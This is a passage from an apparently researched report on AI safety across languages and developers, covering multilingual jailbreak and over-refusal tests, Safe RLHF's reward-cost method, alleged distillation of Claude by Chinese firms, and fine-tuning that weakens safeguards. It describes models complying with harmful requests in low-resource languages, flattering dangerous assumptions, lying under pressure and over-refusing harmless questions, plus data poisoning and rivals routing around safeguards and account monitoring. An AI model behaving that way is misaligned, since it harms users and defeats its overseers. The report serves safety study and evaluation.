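Over-refusal tests have a similar translation problem. An English question about how to "kill a child process" sounds violent but is only about stopping software. A literal Chinese translation may read as an obvious technical phrase, so it no longer tests whether the model can tell a harmless request from a violent one. Zhou and colleagues wrote 250 borderline questions that fit Chinese usage, and found that some models that seemed safe refused too many of them.

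Local knowledge matters for safety even when nobody is trying to get round a safeguard. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. A refusal benchmark wouldn't detect this, because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the related criticism that refusal tests miss models that go along with a user's dangerous assumption. Political answers also change with the language of the prompt, as Kimi K2 Thinking's did between Chinese and English.

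### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes are well placed to run multilingual tests because each can supply people who know its country's languages. In an early pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B's abilities in 14 languages, mainly to learn how to run tests together, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

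A larger exercise did cover safety. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages (English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu), using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The institutes first published the exercise in February 2025, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

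Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the institutes did not say which model was Mistral's. Both models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15% of their English ones. This gap is much smaller than the one in Yoruba, partly because the test included harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

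Jailbreaks were the weakest area. At least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, the models did 8% and 14% worse in English than in their best non-English language.

The exercise also compared human reviewers with an AI judge, the kind of grader most of the studies above relied on. The reviewers and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Small differences between languages in other studies may therefore be due to the AI judge as much as to the model being tested.

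Translation also caused difficulties. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each country instead of translating them literally.

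### How much safety research is only in English

The research's bias toward English makes these gaps harder to find and fix. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. Their own search for work on low-resource languages found 50 relevant papers among about 1,500. African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. Neither review gives a precise figure for how much of all safety research is English-only.

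National totals of safety articles don't reveal this problem, because an American or British university can publish hundreds of papers without testing a model in Yoruba. Researchers in a country with few papers may be the only ones who can write realistic requests in its languages. Oppong's team included people from universities in Uganda, Ghana, Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa. Developers anywhere can use such datasets once they are public, but someone who knows the language has to create them.

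### Which languages need their own data

Most of the protection from safety training in English carries over to the major European languages. Llama and Gemma complied with fewer than 4% of the harmful requests in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian. Developers still need to test their models in these languages, but they probably don't need a separate safety programme for each one.

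For Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, how well safety training carries over depends more on the developer. Gemma complied with 7.9% of the Korean requests, while Llama complied with 29.2%. Official support for a language may help. Yoon and colleagues note that Thai, which gained slightly more protection than English, is the only one of their five non-English languages that Llama 3.3 officially supports. Safety training can also carry over well to a language with fewer resources, such as Swahili. Before Miao and colleagues' training, attacks in Swahili worked 5.2% of the time on Gemma but 48.6% on Llama.

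Models need safety training data in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma each complied with more than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5 complied with about nine in ten in Bashkir and Tajik. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in Yoruba but refused only an estimated 55% of harmful requests. Small models, at least, probably also need data in Amharic, Hausa and Twi. Protection in Belarusian is far better than in Bashkir or Tajik, but the compliance rate is about five times the rate in English.

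Companies that adapt a foreign model to a local language, as several Gulf developers have done for Arabic, should retest its safety afterwards. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the new text is harmless.

Translated examples are a cheap way to start, and Miao and colleagues' results suggest they work well for direct requests. They are less suitable for local slang and customs, and developers of a moderation tool for Singapore found that careless translations made the tool perform worse. The dataset doesn't have to be enormous. In a Hindi project that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

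## How safety methods pass from one developer to another

Researchers at companies and universities publish safety methods, training data and sets of test questions. Companies also release guard models, as Mistral did with Shieldstral. People who change employers take their knowledge with them. A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's answers, or start from its weights, and the new model may pick up some of the existing model's safety behaviour.

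In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight and closed developers often adopt each other's techniques. But Zhou and colleagues point out that developers often reuse English-oriented safeguards in Chinese products without knowing how well they work there. Faults can also spread this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, an attacker can make a model misbehave on particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

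### Peking University's Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came mainly from American and British laboratories. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to teach language models to follow instructions. Anyone who uses RLHF soon finds that helpfulness and safety can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, and anyone choosing the better answer overall must weigh the two.

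In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers work at Peking University, in the group that later studied how a weaker model can correct a stronger one. The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and then compared pairs of answers on each quality. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

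The researchers used these judgements to train two scoring models. The reward model gives each answer a score R for helpfulness. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two answers people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%. The cost model learns similarly from the harmlessness comparisons, but also from the safe and unsafe labels. Its score C should be positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one.

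The language model then practises answering prompts, and training pushes it towards answers with high rewards as long as the average cost stays low enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a later study, writes the goal as:

maximise the average of R, while the average of C ≤ d

Here d is a limit that the developer chooses. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only maximise one number, so Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for problems with a constraint. The multiplier, written λ, is a price on harm. Training maximises:

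average of [R − λ(C − d)]

Suppose, with invented numbers and d set to zero, that a model can respond to a dangerous question in two ways.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Refusal with an offer of other help | 2 | −2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Training favours the instructions at the lower value of λ and the refusal at the higher value. The two score equally when λ is 0.8. Developers don't have to find the right value in advance, because training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ. When the average harm score is above the limit, λ rises and harmful answers are penalised more heavily. When the average is below the limit, λ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness.

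Dai and colleagues compared an adjustable penalty weight for harmful responses with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low weights produced a model that was too willing to help with harm, and very high ones made it less helpful. Even the best fixed weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one.

The limit applies only to the average cost, which is a weakness. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer was very harmful. The researchers wanted every answer to stay below the limit, but found that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

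### What the method achieved

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot they made by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 public examples of instructions and answers. They applied Safe RLHF in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model by hand and added the successful prompts to its training data.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test prompts harmful. After the third round of training, the figure was 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful than Alpaca, so the drop didn't come just from refusing everything.

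These results are from 2023, and the model was small even for that time. The conversations had only one turn, and the researchers wrote much of the test themselves, partly using prompts from their own attacks. The experiment provides little evidence of how well a large modern agent would withstand hours of persistent attack.

The work by Dai and colleagues is a good example of safety research crossing borders. Researchers at a Chinese university used an American company's model and public collections of harmful prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as one of the judges, and then released their own code and data. They warn that a malicious developer could reverse the objective and use the data to train a harmful model.

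Other researchers have built on the work. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that accept images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other versions, including one that replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another version, SafeDPO, drops reinforcement learning and trains the model directly on examples, which should make the method easier to use.

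### From papers to commercial models

RLHF has clearly reached commercial developers, and Bengio and colleagues call it a common and well-established approach. It is much harder to tell which companies use Safe RLHF or something like it, because they describe their safety training only briefly. Z.ai said that it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, and MBZUAI gave K2-V2 examples meant to help it resist jailbreaks. Either description could refer to training with a separate cost model, ordinary RLHF or a collection of written refusals. DeepSeek's report on V4 has no heading about safety, and Mistral disclosed nothing about the safeguards it trained into Medium 3.

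A company can use a method without citing it, so the lack of citations doesn't show that the Peking University work had no effect. But without citations, nobody outside the company can trace a model's good or bad results to that work.

### The allegation against Moonshot

Distillation passes behaviour from one model to another. A developer sends requests to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar replies. This is often uncontroversial. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and its published terms let others use R1 in the same way, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce early training data for its Inkling model.

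Some companies have been accused of distilling other developers' models (training their own on the outputs) without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, CyberScoop reported. In July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the company had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to develop it, and had gone to great lengths to hide this (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

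In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports objections from AI researchers that there was no evidence for the claims, with some pointing to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

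Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them, over periods of different lengths.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
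| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot also forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It allegedly saved some of these exchanges, recovered Claude's hidden reasoning from them and used that reasoning for training. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the accusations to Bloomberg.

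If the account is accurate, Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. That doesn't confirm what Kratsios said about Kimi K3, because the case against Moonshot names Anthropic's Opus models but not Fable or Kimi K3. Anthropic also loses money when rivals copy its models, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its figures. Its head of threat research acknowledged to Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models, though he objects to rivals doing it without authorisation. China's internet regulator has taken part of the report seriously enough to investigate whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude (The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*).

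The alleged forwarding could also affect safety tests, because a tester who reached a Chinese model through its developer's own service might have been grading Claude without knowing it. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly forwarded selected requests that arrived through outside programming tools. FAR.AI's results for V4 Pro don't look like Claude's, since nearly every attack worked, but other testers may want to check theirs. CAISI avoids this problem by running downloaded weights, though that makes some comparisons unfair.

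### Gaps in what a student can copy

A student model can learn only from the answers its developer collects. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32.2% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, which revealed abilities that ordinary users and anyone copying the models could hardly reach.

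That explanation is plausible, but it assumes Moonshot relied heavily on Claude. Kimi K3 could also have been weak at exploits because Moonshot put less effort into them. Chinese models in general have trailed American ones in hacking.

Z.ai's experience is better evidence that blocking a topic can hinder copying. According to Anthropic, the company tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt, so Z.ai's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 was still very good at hacking, so one company's filters may only lead a determined rival to copy a different model.

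Anthropic also says its own experiments show that a distilled student can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. A student that learns to reason better can apply that skill to almost anything, so developers shouldn't count on gaps in the data to keep a copied model harmless. This is consistent with The Decoder's explanation, since a student could become better at hacking and still remain far behind its teacher.

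### Whether refusals and honesty survive

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer when another company distils it. This must be true of system-level safeguards, because a filter or an account check runs on Anthropic's servers and is not part of Claude's answers. Refusals are answers, though, so a model trained on enough of them should learn to refuse. But a company that wants a better programming model will mostly collect answers about programming, and has no reason to ask Claude thousands of questions about poisons. If it gets refusals anyway, it may delete them as useless.

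Refusals may carry over when one model is trained on another's outputs. K2-Think refused most direct harmful requests although MBZUAI gave it no training aimed at safety, so it may have learned to refuse from another model's conversations. V4 Pro, which DeepSeek distilled from its own expert models, also refused direct harmful requests reliably. Both were weak against jailbreaks. Neither developer published a comparison of teacher and student on the same requests, which would show whether the refusals carried over. They may have come from other training.

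Anthropic alleges that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Benchmark results collected by the Future of Life Institute allow a rough comparison. Qwen3.6-max refused harmful requests as often as Opus 4.7, but it gave out hazardous virology information much more readily and lied more than twice as often under pressure.

If Qwen3.6-max did learn from Claude, as alleged, then a model trained this way can refuse as reliably as Claude but lack Claude's caution about virology and much of its honesty. But Alibaba may have trained the refusals itself or added a filter to its service. People outside the company can't tell what Claude's answers contributed, because they have no version of Qwen3.6-max that never learned from Claude to compare it with.

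The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would allow a much cleaner experiment. Their weights are public, as are the weights of R1 and the Qwen and Llama models they started from, so a tester could give all of them the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and honesty questions. If a distilled model refused less often than the Llama model it started from, distillation would be the most likely cause, because little else had changed.

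The choice of teacher model could matter more in future. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. In the Future of Life Institute's results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than Claude on virology and honesty. If student models do pick up such habits from their teachers, Moonshot's models could end up less cautious than if Anthropic had not shut it out.

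### Starting from another company's weights

A developer that builds on a finished chatbot also gets its safety training, but can easily damage it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Shanghai AI Lab saw dishonesty spread in a similar way.

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that well-meaning users can do this by accident, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. A hospital that adapts a model to its medical records might check that the model's summaries have improved, but never find out that it's also easier to persuade the model to help with a crime.

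One plausible reason is that refusals depend on a small part of the model. Miao and colleagues found that the pathways most important for refusing made up less than 1% of the parameters in Llama and Gemma. Ordinary training examples reward the model for doing what the user asks and contain hardly any refusals, so they don't protect those pathways from change.

Developers can repair much of the damage with more safety training. Miao and colleagues made Llama much safer in other languages by training it on translated refusals. But they were repairing a weakness in the original model, so their experiment doesn't show how well refusals would recover after ordinary training had weakened them. Dai and colleagues' results are also encouraging on this point, since Alpaca gave harmful answers about half the time before they started.

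*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes another approach, which balances reward against a safety penalty as the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. A company could use a similar method with an adapted model, or put a guard model around it. People who download the weights can leave out both, as they can other added safeguards.

A developer that starts from another's model can also make it safer, as Huawei and Zhejiang University tried to do with DeepSeek's R1. Whether the model becomes safer or more dangerous depends a lot on whether the new developer retests it after each round of training.

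### What stays inside a company

Some of the most useful safety work can't be shared through a paper or a set of weights. Account monitoring is the clearest example. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans, but its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. Better refusals would have helped little, because the fraud was visible only in the pattern across many conversations.

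Monitoring also takes persistence. In the ten days that Anthropic describes, Moonshot allegedly spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which looks like normal use. Anthropic says it therefore tries to connect accounts to the organisation behind them, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for people who run the model on their own computers.

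A company that hosts a popular model also has data its competitors lack. It sees which attacks real people try and can use them to train its next model. A developer whose customers mostly download its weights sees fewer of these attacks and has to invent more of its own.

Large teams of testers and crowdworkers are expensive for anyone. Dai and colleagues called the cost of their experiment substantial, although they worked with one small model and paid crowdworkers roughly $7 to $9 an hour. A company with a frontier model also needs specialists in biology and cybersecurity, and has to repeat the work for every major release.

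Finally, a developer has to want the result. According to Bengio and colleagues, three leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) strengthened the safeguards on their new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons, although the companies could have waited for proof of danger. Safeguards can delay a release and annoy customers whose harmless requests the model declines, and competitors may be unwilling to accept either drawback. A published method can reduce these drawbacks, but a company still has to be willing to accept them.

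### Are public methods enough?

One argument that published methods are enough is that developers have done well in places with very different amounts of research. Without a filter, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted all of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. Alibaba's closed Qwen model tied for first place in resisting jailbreaks, and French, Chinese and American companies have built guard models of about the same quality. Some of the worst failures also didn't come from a lack of secret knowledge, since one of the attacks that broke V4 Pro's safeguards was already on social media.

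Tests with adaptive attacks give some support to the view that unpublished practice matters more. In CAISI's hijacking tests on one of Anthropic's models, an attack designed for that model worked far more often than the best standard attack. A developer that trains only against public attacks won't be prepared for ones tailored to its model. Even against the leading companies' models, skilled attackers who get ten attempts succeed about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. In Concordia's 2025 comparison, only the GPT and Claude families consistently did well against jailbreaks, although every developer had access to the same papers. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably either know something about building defences that they haven't published or work much harder at it.

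Lack of effort is hard to distinguish from lack of know-how, but Google's poor results in Giskard's jailbreak tests suggest that effort explains a good deal, because a company with so many safety researchers probably had the know-how. Public methods are probably enough for a developer in any country that wants its model to refuse direct harmful requests and withstand familiar attacks. Unpublished experience is likely to matter more for defending against attackers who keep inventing new methods and for spotting misuse on a hosted service.
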